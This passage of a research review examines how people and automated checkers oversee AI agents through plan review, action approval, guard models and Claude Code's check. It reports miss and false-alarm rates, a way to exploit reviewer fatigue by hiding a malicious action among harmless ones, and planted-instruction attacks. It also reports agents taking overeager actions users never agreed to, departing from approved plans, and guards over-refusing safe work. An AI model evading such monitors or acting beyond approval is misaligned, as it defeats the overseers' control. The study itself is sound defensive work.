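Some of this improvement may be due to the agent rather than its supervisors. Without supervision, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. In supervised runs, people avoided at least 90% of the dark patterns in each of those 11 tasks, but between 25% and 82% in the five where Operator had asked for confirmation. The experiment shows that a cautious agent and a person together usually did at least as well as a person alone, but it doesn't isolate what the person added.

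Supervision also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked and missed manipulative claims about the others. One participant said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

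Approving single actions could have the same effect, because each request shows the option the agent chose but not the ones it rejected. A plan could list the alternatives, as Waypoint's plans do, but an ordinary plan also shows only the chosen option. An agent often finds the alternatives only when it reaches the page.

### Overviews that look reasonable

A summary might help if single actions are too narrow and full histories too long. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three Microsoft Research studies that used Magentic-UI to examine how people check an agent's record. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Participants mostly checked the record after the agent had finished, so the studies did not test approval before an action. They are still relevant to plan review because a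 plan, like a summary, is an overview of an agent's steps.

In the first study, participants used the existing interface, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. They found the list long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the answer. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

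The second study compared three shorter overviews of completed tasks. One was a flowchart of the agent's main actions in order. Another was a written summary with its claims linked to screenshots. The third was a checklist of the requirements for a correct answer, along with the assumptions the agent had made.

| Overview | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers recognised | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
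| Flowchart of the process | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Summary with linked evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Of the overviews, the flowchart focused most on the process and was the worst at revealing errors. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's approach had seemed sensible. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Participants in He and colleagues' experiment similarly trusted flawed plans because the steps looked orderly. The ranking of the overviews is tentative because each was tested on different tasks, with only two wrong answers.

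For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the requirements and assumptions into the full record, with links to the evidence. They compared this interface with the original one on eight tasks, half of which had wrong answers. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new interface and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. When they spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one.

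These results mostly concern errors in execution, such as a guessed price, which a plan written in advance could not have shown. They give reviewers reason not to treat a sensible plan as evidence that the agent will carry it out correctly. They are weaker evidence about whether people can spot a dangerous step written in the plan. One participant said the flowchart wasn't enough to find errors unless a step rested on a wrong overall assumption, which is the kind of mistake plan review should catch.

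The second study also suggests that reviewers could read plans better by first listing what must be true at the end, rather than asking whether the steps look reasonable. In the backup example, one requirement would be that a restorable copy of the database still exists. Comparing the plan with that requirement exposes the problem even though both steps look routine.

### Attention as a limited budget

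Designers often respond to approval fatigue by asking people about fewer actions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan uses a simulation to estimate how many requests would be best. A guard model gives each action a risk score and sends the higher-scoring actions to a person. It lets the rest run, including some that are dangerous.

Turan assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes and starts to tire after C requests. The chance that the reviewer judges the nth request correctly is then:

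p(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer judges the first 25 requests correctly. The chance of a correct judgment then falls to 60% at the 45th request and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th. Turan applied this formula to 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to include many difficult cases.

| Requests before the reviewer tires (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if the person sees everything |
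|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, the safest policy does not send the person every action. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With C = 25 and a guard model that refers 88% of routine actions to the person, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the guard model refers only 26% of routine actions, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions.

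Turan's study simulates reviewers rather than testing people, and its result that more requests can reduce safety follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve. Anthropic's testers did get worse as prompts accumulated, but they started by catching about 17% of dangerous commands, while Turan's simulated reviewer starts at 100%. If real reviewers are that weak from the beginning, limiting prompts preserves much less attention, and the quality of the guard model matters more than the number of prompts.

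The moderate agreement on which actions are risky, the kappa of 0.52 mentioned earlier, did not come from people either. The three raters were versions of a language model that Turan told to act as cautious, pragmatic and compliance-minded reviewers. The pragmatic one rated 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one rated only 45 safe. People might agree with each other more or less than these raters did.

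In this model, plan review saves reviewers' attention only if it replaces some of the later requests. If the organisation keeps every action prompt, plan review adds to their work. Reviewing actions in groups might take less attention. In the checkpoint experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people who checked the agent's work at intervals spent 38% less time on each check than people who reviewed everything at the end. Checking at intervals cut total task time by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

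Developers who review an agent's code carefully may not review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 201 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review.

Reviewers' attention can also fade before they get tired. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people checked an agent's code, which sometimes contained a hidden defect. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks, and in 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They caught half of the hidden defects in tasks that came right after one where the agent's code had visibly failed. When a single task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. A visible failure may therefore keep reviewers alert only briefly, though the second figure comes from only six people.

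## Tests of automated plan and action checkers

A guard model can check the five-hundredth action of the day as thoroughly as the first. If a guard model checks every action, plan review is no longer needed to save people's attention. Plan review could still add safety by exposing dangerous combinations of actions before the first step runs. How much it adds depends on what an automated plan checker would catch that a good automated action checker would miss.

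Two rates matter for both kinds of checker. The detection rate is the share of dangerous plans or actions that the checker flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe ones that it flags. Some studies report only an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct.

### Checkers that read plans

#### NEXUS

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks an agent's plan before any tool runs. The plan must be in a structured format, where each step specifies the tool, its exact arguments, the permissions needed, the likely cost and the kind of effect, and states whether the step is irreversible or touches sensitive data.

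NEXUS applies nine fixed rules to the plan to detect problems such as a missing permission, an irreversible action, an exceeded budget, a wildcard in a file operation, or untrusted text that leads to a privileged step. An argument inspector also searches for passwords, sensitive files and database fields, and suspicious web addresses. NEXUS rates the severity of each problem from low to critical. Separately, a simple statistical model estimates the probability ρ that the plan is unsafe from nine features, such as the plan's length, its total cost and whether it deletes anything.

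The program then goes down a list and takes the first decision that applies.

| What NEXUS finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| Two or more critical problems | Block the plan |
| One critical problem, and ρ is at least 0.75 | Block the plan |
| One critical problem, and ρ is below 0.75 | Ask the user |
| A high-severity problem | Ask the user |
| A medium-severity problem | Send the plan back for revision |
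| None of these, but ρ is at least 0.70 | Ask the user |
| Anything else | Let the plan run |

NEXUS would block the plan in the backup example if its rules rated both steps as critical. It would do so by counting two problems, and it would count the same two even if the agent made a fresh backup first. A formal checker with a rule about restorable copies could tell those plans apart. Most of NEXUS's rules concern one step at a time, so an action checker could apply them just as well.

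Hossain and colleagues tested NEXUS on five sets of cases.

| Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plans built from the researchers' own templates | 128 | F1 of 0.949 |
| Recorded agent runs from R-Judge, a public benchmark | 564 | Flagged 86% of unsafe runs; 86% of its alarms were correct |
| Plans affected by planted instructions, with safe counterparts | 200 | Flagged all 100 unsafe plans and 1 of 100 safe ones |
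| Plans written without reference to the rules | 200 | Flagged 65 of 71 plans it should have blocked and 16 of 35 it should have let through |
| Harmful and harmless tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of tool misuse | 352 | Flagged about 70% of harmful tasks and 68% of harmless ones |

The last result is close to chance. AgentHarm pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones that need the same tools, and the researchers gave NEXUS the list of tools without the wording of the request. Posting an edited photo might be advertising or harassment, and the tool list is the same either way. A plan checker therefore needs to see what the user asked for.

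The template results are probably too favourable, because the same researchers wrote the templates and the rules. They describe such scores as upper bounds. They report 428 plans, but the 300 for training, 63 for setting the thresholds and 128 for testing add up to 491. Since 428 minus 300 is 128, the test set may include the 63 plans used to set the thresholds. Any such overlap should matter little for detection, because changing the thresholds did not change the F1 score.

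The test with plans written independently of the rules is more informative, although its published counts don't exactly match its summary scores. In that test, NEXUS flagged nearly half of the safe plans. It never sent a plan back for revision, though revision was the right answer for 40 of the 200 plans. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, was better at separating safe from unsafe plans (an F1 of 0.956 against 0.881) but took about 1.2 seconds per plan instead of 0.2 milliseconds. Both are fast enough that automated plan review adds almost no delay.

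#### Safiron

In October 2025, Huang and colleagues introduced Safiron, a language model with 8 billion parameters that evaluates an agent's complete plan before the agent starts. They trained it on synthetic examples from AuraGen, a system that writes harmless plans and then inserts different kinds of risk into them.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Safiron with the paper's own action checker. Averaged over several benchmarks, Safiron correctly judged 56.4% of finished runs and 65.3% of single actions. Its best score was 76.8%, on a set of actions where another guard scored 71.1% without catching any dangerous ones.

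Zheng and colleagues gave Safiron finished runs and single actions rather than plans, so these results are little evidence of how well it reviews plans. They do show that a checker made for plans may do badly at reviewing actions, so an organisation that wants to review both may need two checkers or a more general model.

#### PSG-Agent

*PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring added safety by testing a system with and without its plan monitor. The system adapts its safety rules to the user. For example, advice to take an ordinary painkiller may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone on blood thinners.

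The system builds a profile from the user's chat history and turns it into a set of safety criteria. The plan monitor compares the agent's plan with those criteria. It can pass the plan, send it back, or add limits on a tool's arguments and how often the agent may call it. A "tool firewall" enforces the limits at every call, and a response guard checks the final answer.

On about 2,900 test cases, the whole system refused 61.6% of the requests it should have refused. Its reported scores imply that it wrongly refused about 4% of the others. Wu and colleagues then removed one component at a time and had three language models judge the results by majority vote.

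| Version | Safe overall | Safe behaviour | Helpful | Clear refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.2% | 91.7% | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| Without the plan monitor | 78.0% | 79.0% | 59.7% | 24.6% |
| Without the response guard | 79.3% | 80.9% | 59.4% | 31.9% |
| Without the component that sets the criteria | 83.3% | 85.4% | 68.1% | 74.0% |

Without the plan monitor, the share of unsafe runs rose from 8.8% to 22.0%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the monitor prevented 60% of the unsafe runs that the rest of the system would have let through.

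That probably overstates the benefit of plan review. Removing the monitor also removed the limits that the firewall enforces on each call, so the experiment weakened action review as well. Removing the response guard, which mainly checks the final text, made the agent's behaviour almost as unsafe. This may be partly because the response guard can send work back to earlier stages, but the system may also work badly when any part is missing. A cleaner test would keep the firewall's limits and remove only the monitor's power to send a plan back.

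### Checkers that read actions

#### StepGuard

StepGuard is a small language model, with 4 billion parameters, that judges each of an agent's actions before it runs. Its input is the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and the agent's earlier actions with their results.

Real examples of dangerous actions are rare, so Zheng and colleagues generated their training examples. They created a run with one dangerous step, kept everything before that step, and wrote two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses, and in the other, it recognises the risk and finds a safer way to carry on. They also generated harmless runs with the same tools, so that StepGuard would not learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself. During reinforcement learning, they gave extra weight to safe or dangerous examples, whichever kind StepGuard was judging less accurately.

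In a comparison of training methods, the final version of the checker caught 86.4% of unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 21.6% of safe ones. On 100 records of finished runs that people had checked by hand, it caught 88% of unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 24% of safe ones.

These test sets contain many safe cases that resemble dangerous ones, so they may overstate how often a checker would block ordinary actions. A checker that blocked a fifth of ordinary actions would be unusable. Zheng and colleagues also tested StepGuard while agents were working.

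| Live test | Harm without a guard | Harm with StepGuard | Ordinary tasks completed without a guard | Ordinary tasks completed with StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (planted instructions) | 25.1% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn (planted instructions) | 21.2% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | 22.8% | 3.4% | 70.9% | 52.8% |

In the first two tests, harm means a successful attack, and in AgentHarm it means the benchmark's score for malicious behaviour. StepGuard prevented nearly all the harm on AgentDojo without making the agent less useful, so plan review could add almost no safety there. StepGuard was much more disruptive on AgentHarm. Each check took about 0.6 seconds, and checks took up 7% of the time spent on an AgentDojo task.

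#### The check in Claude Code

Anthropic has published error rates for each stage of Claude Code's automated check. The first stage, the quick filter, leans towards blocking.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Missed, of 52 real overeager actions | Missed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

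The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate for overeager actions is the most realistic of the miss rates, because those actions come from real sessions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 17% is roughly in line with the later test on planted commands, where the check missed 11%.

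In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried changing the model's instructions to correct this, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

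An approved plan might help with this problem. If the plan names the overwrite, the user has clearly agreed to it; otherwise, the checker has a good reason to block it. Plan review would then improve action review, which the earlier model of added safety doesn't account for. It could also make action review worse, because a checker might treat approval of a vague step such as "tidy up the branch" as permission for anything related. Anthropic doesn't report testing either effect.

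Claude Code has a limited form of automated plan review. When its agent delegates work to another agent, an automated check reviews the assignment before the second agent starts. Otherwise, the check on the second agent would treat the assignment as the user's own request, and so treat everything in it as authorised. Anthropic doesn't report separate results for this step.

#### A guard for agents with skills

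Agents can also load "skills", reusable written instructions for common jobs. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, found that harmless skills made agents better at harmless tasks but also more likely to take unsafe actions when a user made a harmful request. The success rate and the unsafe-action rate both rose by an average of 10.3 percentage points across five models and three benchmarks.

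They then added a guard model that judges each action. Its input includes the user's request and up to 20 earlier steps, but not the skill or the agent's reasoning. If it blocks an action, the run ends. The table shows results for agents with skills.

| Benchmark | Harmful requests with an unsafe action, no guard | With guard | Harmless tasks completed, no guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
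| SafeAgentBench (household tasks) | 86.7% | 44.0% | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| AgentHarm (online tools) | 30.7% | 6.9% | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| LPS-Bench (computer use) | 66.2% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 52.3% |

Zhang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. The loss of 3 to 8 percentage points in completed harmless tasks is the nearest substitute.

The guard left far more harm than StepGuard did on AgentDojo, especially in household tasks. On LPS-Bench, agents with the guard achieved the harmful goal in only 3.1% of runs but took at least one unsafe action in 20.0%. So in about 17% of runs, the agent acted unsafely without achieving the harmful goal. A plan reviewer might have stopped those runs before the first step, but a check on the user's request could have done the same, because the request itself was harmful.

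### Errors per action and errors per plan

The 0.4% false-alarm rate applies to every action, so false alarms add up over a run. If a run contains 40 actions that need checking, and the errors are independent, a safe run has about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm. In the earlier example of 10,000 tasks, the check in Claude Code would wrongly block about 1,600 actions, compared with the 495 safe plans sent back at the 5% error rate assumed there.

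So a plan checker can have a much higher error rate per decision and still interrupt less work. But Anthropic says a wrongly blocked action usually makes the agent retry once, whereas a rejected plan may have to wait for a person.

If a harmful run includes several dangerous actions, an action checker has several chances to catch it, while a plan checker normally judges the plan only once. The extra chances help less than their number suggests, because a model that misreads one action may misread the next for the same reason. The best way to compare the checkers is by the share of harmful runs and the share of harmless runs that each one stops.

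### What history adds

A checker that sees only the current request can miss harm that is spread across several. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues wrote 120 sessions to test this, 95 of them unsafe. In some unsafe sessions, the agent gained more permissions with each request, and in others it read sensitive data in one turn and sent it out in another. When NEXUS reviewed each turn's plan separately, it caught none of the 95. After the researchers gave it a memory of exposed data, accumulated permissions, repeated unsafe attempts and total cost, it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms in the 25 safe sessions.

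The perfect score is not surprising, because the unsafe sessions closely match what the memory records. The more useful finding is that a plan checker also needs history. The added memory doesn't depend on seeing future steps, so an action checker could use it too.

Having the history is not always enough to stop attacks. Dai and colleagues compared their defence against divided requests with two others, one of which keeps a running memory of possible risks and checks each pending action against it. The better of those two let 20–34% of attacks succeed, depending on the model. In the new defence, a small trained component compresses the whole conversation into a signal inside the agent's own model, which steers the model before it writes the next action. This defence let fewer than 8% of attacks succeed, and fewer than 7% with kinds of tools it had not been trained on. It needs access to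 the model's internals, so it isn't an independent reviewer. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of history.

More history can make a checker worse, as Anthropic found when it added the agent's messages and tool results to its checker's input. But StepGuard's input includes tool results and it does well on planted instructions, so the right amount of context may depend on how the developer trained the checker.

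A history-aware checker can also correct an agent without stopping it. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that several existing guards detected 58.57% of planted instructions on average. Even when a guard detected the attack, the agent almost never completed the user's legitimate task.

Sun and colleagues trained a guard that can let an action run, refuse it, or tell the agent what to change. The "action plan" in their title is the agent's next step, not a plan for the whole task. In tests with four different agents, the average success rate of attacks fell from 74.45% to 10.42%, and the share of legitimate tasks completed rose from 28.45% to 68.60%. With one of the agents, Qwen3-32B, an older guard in the same framework blocked slightly more attacks hidden in tool results, but the agent completed under 1% of the legitimate tasks,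 compared with 62% under the new guard. An action checker can therefore let an agent revise a step instead of just rejecting it, which is often given as an argument for plan review.

### The same checker on single actions and whole runs

Zheng and colleagues had the same models judge both whole runs and single actions. If danger were much easier to see in a complete sequence, the models should judge whole runs more accurately.

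| Checker | Accuracy on finished runs | Accuracy on single actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (general model) | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| StepGuard | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| TS-Guard (guard for single actions) | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| AgentDoG (guard for agent runs) | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| Safiron (guard for plans) | 56.4% | 65.3% |

GPT-5.4 and StepGuard did about equally well at both levels. The more specialised guards varied widely. AgentDoG judged finished runs slightly better than the model its developers started from, but its accuracy on single actions was 27 percentage points lower, apparently because it flags too many actions. In a related test, it flagged almost three-quarters of the safe cases.

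The table shows no benefit from seeing the whole sequence, but it is weak evidence on that point. The two columns come from different benchmarks, so the cases may not be equally difficult. The record of a finished run is also more informative than a plan, because it includes the exact arguments and everything the agent discovered along the way. To find out what the extra steps add, researchers would need to show a checker the same dangerous action alone, with its history, and as part of the original plan.

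### Writing a safe plan

Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) also tested models on actions and plans in *CAPSafe*, but the two tests measure different skills. In the action test, a model reads a description of a simulated home and decides whether a single action by a household robot, such as wiping a stove burner that may still be hot, is safe. The test has 500 safe and 500 unsafe examples. In the plan test, the model writes a complete plan for a chore, and a simulator carries it out and counts the hazards. No one reviews the plan, so the results don't show whether a model can spot danger in a plan that another model wrote.

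In one version of the plan test, the model checked its own plan for hazards and revised it before the simulator ran it. The table compares this version with one that used the same instructions and examples without the revision.

| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Safe actions wrongly rejected | Plans without hazards | Plans without hazards, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 99.2% | 22.7% | 79.4% | 84.8% |
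| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 16.0% | 60.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 96.4% | 21.4% | 60.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 6.6% | 50.6% | 50.8% |

Farag and colleagues conclude that models can recognise unsafe actions but struggle to keep a long plan safe. Part of this gap arises because each home contains about 12 possible hazards, and a plan counts as safe only if none of them occurs. A model that handled each hazard correctly 95% of the time would produce a safe plan only 54% of the time, if its errors were independent. A model can therefore judge individual steps well and still score poorly on whole plans.

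Revision helped the stronger models, which suggests that revising a plan can remove some dangers before the agent acts. The share of Claude-Sonnet-4.5's plans that were both safe and successful rose from 53.5% to 63.8%. But a model that checks its own plan can overlook the same dangers it overlooked when writing it, and revision also damaged some plans. GPT-5-mini completed 79.8% of its tasks before revision and 60.9% after, so its share of safe and successful plans fell from 53.1% to 48.1%. Newer models have since replaced the ones Farag and colleagues tested, and they may miss fewer dangers and damage fewer plans.

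An independent action checker might have caught many of the remaining hazards, since every model in the table recognised more than 90% of unsafe actions when shown them one at a time. Farag and colleagues did not test such a checker. In a preliminary test, they had models choose one step at a time instead of writing the whole plan first, and found no significant improvement. They suggest this is because the models already had a full description of the home, so carrying out a step gave them no new information.

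### Which checker the benchmarks favour

Many of the plan tests are too easy because they use more complete plans than a working agent could write in advance, since agents rarely have a full description of their surroundings. NEXUS's benchmarks supply a complete plan with exact arguments. For R-Judge, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues built the plan from actions an agent had already carried out. Such a plan includes steps the agent chose only after reading a file or a web page, which a plan written at the start could not contain.

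The tests on planted instructions have the same problem. NEXUS caught every unsafe plan in them, but the agent had written most of those plans after reading the hostile text. Suppose a user approves a plan to summarise ten web pages, and the fourth page contains an instruction to email out a password. The approved plan doesn't include an email, so NEXUS could catch the attack only if the agent submitted a new plan after reading that page. At that point, plan review is much like action review.

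AgentDojo and AgentDyn favour action checkers because the agent encounters the attack while it works, and the harm usually appears in a specific tool call that doesn't fit the user's request. Such attacks are a serious risk in practice, but testing against them provides little evidence about combinations of calls like the one in the backup example, where each call fits the request.

None of these studies gives a plan checker the agent's original plan and an action checker the same run, then counts what each stops. Zheng and colleagues tested Safiron and StepGuard on the same cases, but the tests included no plans. Wu and colleagues' system had both kinds of check, but removing the plan monitor changed both checks.

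Such a study would not be difficult to run. Researchers could have an agent write a plan, save it, and then carry out the task in a sandbox while a history-aware checker judges each action. A second checker would see only the request and the saved plan. The harmful runs that only the second checker flags would be a direct measure of the added safety. The tasks should include dangerous combinations of actions, planted instructions, and enough ordinary work to measure false alarms.

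### What an automated plan check might add

Until someone runs that study, the earlier model gives a rough estimate. Its other assumptions stay the same: 40% of dangers are visible in the plan, and plan review catches 60% of the visible ones that the action checker misses. If the action checker misses 17% of dangers, as Claude Code's did on overeager actions, an automated plan check would stop about 4 more harmful runs out of 100. If the plan check used the same model as the action checker and so caught only 20% of the visible dangers it missed, it would stop 1 or 2 more.

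Suppose the plan check wrongly flags 1% of safe plans, as NEXUS did on its easiest controls. Among 10,000 tasks, 100 of them harmful, it would raise 99 false alarms, or about 24 for each harmful run it stops that the action checker would have missed. If a person spends three minutes on each flagged plan, review would take at most seven hours, or less than two hours per additional harmful run stopped. Having people read all 10,000 plans, with the same action checker in place, would take about 120 hours per additional harmful run stopped, assuming they caught the same dangers.

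The advantage shrinks quickly as false alarms increase. At a 10% false alarm rate, people would need about 50 hours to read the 990 false alarms. NEXUS wrongly flagged 46% of the safe plans in its harder test, so how much human time automated plan review takes will depend on how often it flags ordinary plans as dangerous.

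## Whether agents carry out the plans that were approved

A reviewer who rejects a plan stops the run, whatever the agent would have done next. A reviewer who corrects a plan and then approves it depends on the agent to follow the corrected version. In the earlier model of added safety, plan review stops a(1 − q)r of the harmful runs. If each of those catches is a correction rather than a rejection, and f is the chance that the agent keeps to it, the added safety falls to:

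a(1 − q)rf

With the model's first set of numbers, plan review prevents 12 harmful runs in 100 if agents always comply. In Felder and colleagues' study, agents kept to 61% of developers' requests with ordinary plan modes and 94% with Waypoint. At those rates, plan review would prevent about 7 and 11 harmful runs in 100, respectively. Many of those requests concerned tests, so agents might treat safety corrections differently.

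The difference between the plan an agent stated and what it then did is the plan-execution gap.

### How often agents depart from their plans

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured the gap between declared plans and execution. They tested three models on household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified). Each model first declared whether it would organise the work as a fixed list of steps, a list to revise after each step, a hierarchy of subgoals, or several candidate plans to try out. It then wrote a plan. An ordinary agent loop carried out the task with the plan in view, but nothing forced it to follow the plan.

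A program checked whether the agent carried out the plan's steps in the declared order. The table gives the share of runs that passed.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of those with eight or more.

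These rates are rough, because it is often unclear whether an action carries out a given step. Two people who judged 100 of the runs agreed with each other only modestly (a kappa of 0.35), and the program agreed with them about as well. The measure also isn't designed to assess safety. It counts a skipped step as a failure even if the step turned out to be unnecessary, and it ignores extra actions, so an agent that completed every step and also emailed the customer list to a stranger would pass.

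Oota and colleagues then built a separate execution program for each type of plan. These programs control the order of the work, so the agent can't depart from the plan's structure. The table shows the share of tasks DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed.

| Tasks | Plan in view, not enforced | Fixed list enforced | List revised after each step | Hierarchy of subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% | 84.0% |
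| Mind2Web | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% | 44.2% |
| WebArena | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% | 53.7% |

Holding the agent to a fixed list lowered its score by 10 percentage points on WebArena and did not lower it on the other three sets. The comparison isn't exact, because the model chose its own type of plan in the first column and had to use one type for every task in the others. The researchers' headline result, a rise from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, comes from the program that tries several plans and picks the best attempt, so the extra attempts account for some of that gain.

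An agent that follows the steps in order may still not finish them. With a fixed list of steps on ALFWorld, the models completed every step within their action limit in only 54–73% of tasks. An unfinished plan can be worse than one never started, such as when the agent deletes the old backups and then runs out of actions before making a new one.

### When the plan comes from someone else

An agent may treat its own plan differently from one that a person has rewritten. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied plans that agents received as instructions. They analysed 21,120 runs in which four models fixed software bugs using SWE-agent, a widely used harness. Its standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers also tried six variations and a version with no plan.

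They scored compliance as

(coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

where coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run, order is the share that first appear in the right sequence, and fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of planned and unplanned phases together. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits scores about 0.63, because it skipped half the plan. One that completes all four phases and adds a kind of work nobody asked for scores about 0.93. The score suits research on competence, but the agent with the unplanned work may be the more dangerous of the two.

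Models departed from the plan in different ways. GPT-5 mini often skipped writing the test that reproduces the bug when the bug was easy, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but also ran the project's existing tests, which is good practice. When the researchers told Devstral-small to patch the code before writing the test that reproduces the bug, it usually still wrote the test first.

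All four models fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan, and repeating it every five steps raised success, which suggests that agents partly lose track of a plan as the run grows longer. But the models often did worse with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. Some of this was due to a technical fault, since DeepSeek-R1 produced malformed tool calls in 349 runs when the plan left out the test that reproduces the bug. Still, the result fits He and colleagues' finding that people can make a plan worse by deleting steps that look redundant.

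The standard plan sometimes hindered the models too. For each model, there were between 4 and 16 bugs that it consistently fixed only when it had no plan. In the cases Liu and colleagues inspected, the model following the plan had written a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then kept changing its patch to pass that test.

### Steps that cannot run as written

Agents can't follow a plan that contains an impossible step. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models write such plans. They described 50 tasks, such as placing patients in suitable hospital beds, in ordinary language and kept a hidden formal model of each one. The formal model determines whether an action is applicable, meaning its preconditions hold at that moment.

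Depending on the prompting method, 46–64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an inapplicable action. When agents instead acted one step at a time, under rules that stopped a run at the first violation, 66–68% of runs ended with an inapplicable action. Agents had looked at the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. Having the same model review each proposed action in a separate call barely changed the rate of violations, probably because the reviewer couldn't look up the state.

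The researchers used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and smaller versions of both, and excluded models trained to reason at length. Current models should make far fewer of these errors. In ordinary use, attempting an impossible action also tends to produce an error message rather than an accident. The danger is that the agent, unable to carry out the approved plan, may then improvise a fallback. Where a formal model of the task exists, a program can find the impossible step before anyone reviews the plan.

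### Which departures void the approval

Suppose an engineer has corrected the plan in the backup example. The agent will now make a fresh backup on a second server, test that it can be restored, delete the old backups and run the migration. The agent might depart from this plan in several ways while carrying it out.

| What the agent does | Does the approval still cover it? |
|---|---|
| Finds the migration script in a different folder and runs it | Yes, if it is the same script |
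| Checks the free space on the second server first | Yes, because looking changes nothing |
| Finds the second server full and puts the backup in public storage | No, because this exposes the data |
| Deletes the old backups before testing the new one | No, because the order was the safeguard |
| Continues after the restore test fails | No, because the engineer was relying on the test |

When an agent departs from an approved plan, the approval still holds if everything the reviewer relied on stays the same: the effects, the targets, who receives data, and any order or condition that makes a step safe. The size of the departure is a poor guide to whether the approval holds. Swapping two approved steps can destroy data, while twenty unplanned file reads may do no harm, although reading a malicious file can mislead the agent.

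*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) presents a scoring guide for language models that judge whether an agent followed its plan. An agent that had to replan can get full marks if it followed the revised plan exactly, and it gets the lowest mark if it ignored the revision. The score therefore distinguishes replanning from departing from the plan, but it doesn't establish that anyone approved the revised plan.

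A rule against all departures from the plan would stop agents whenever they needed to adapt. Halting every run that failed Oota and colleagues' check would have stopped 55–88% of runs on three of the four sets of tasks. Sending each of those runs to a person would bring back approval fatigue. A more practical rule lets the agent look things up freely and use substitutes named in the plan, but requires a new decision for anything else that changes data, spends money or contacts someone.

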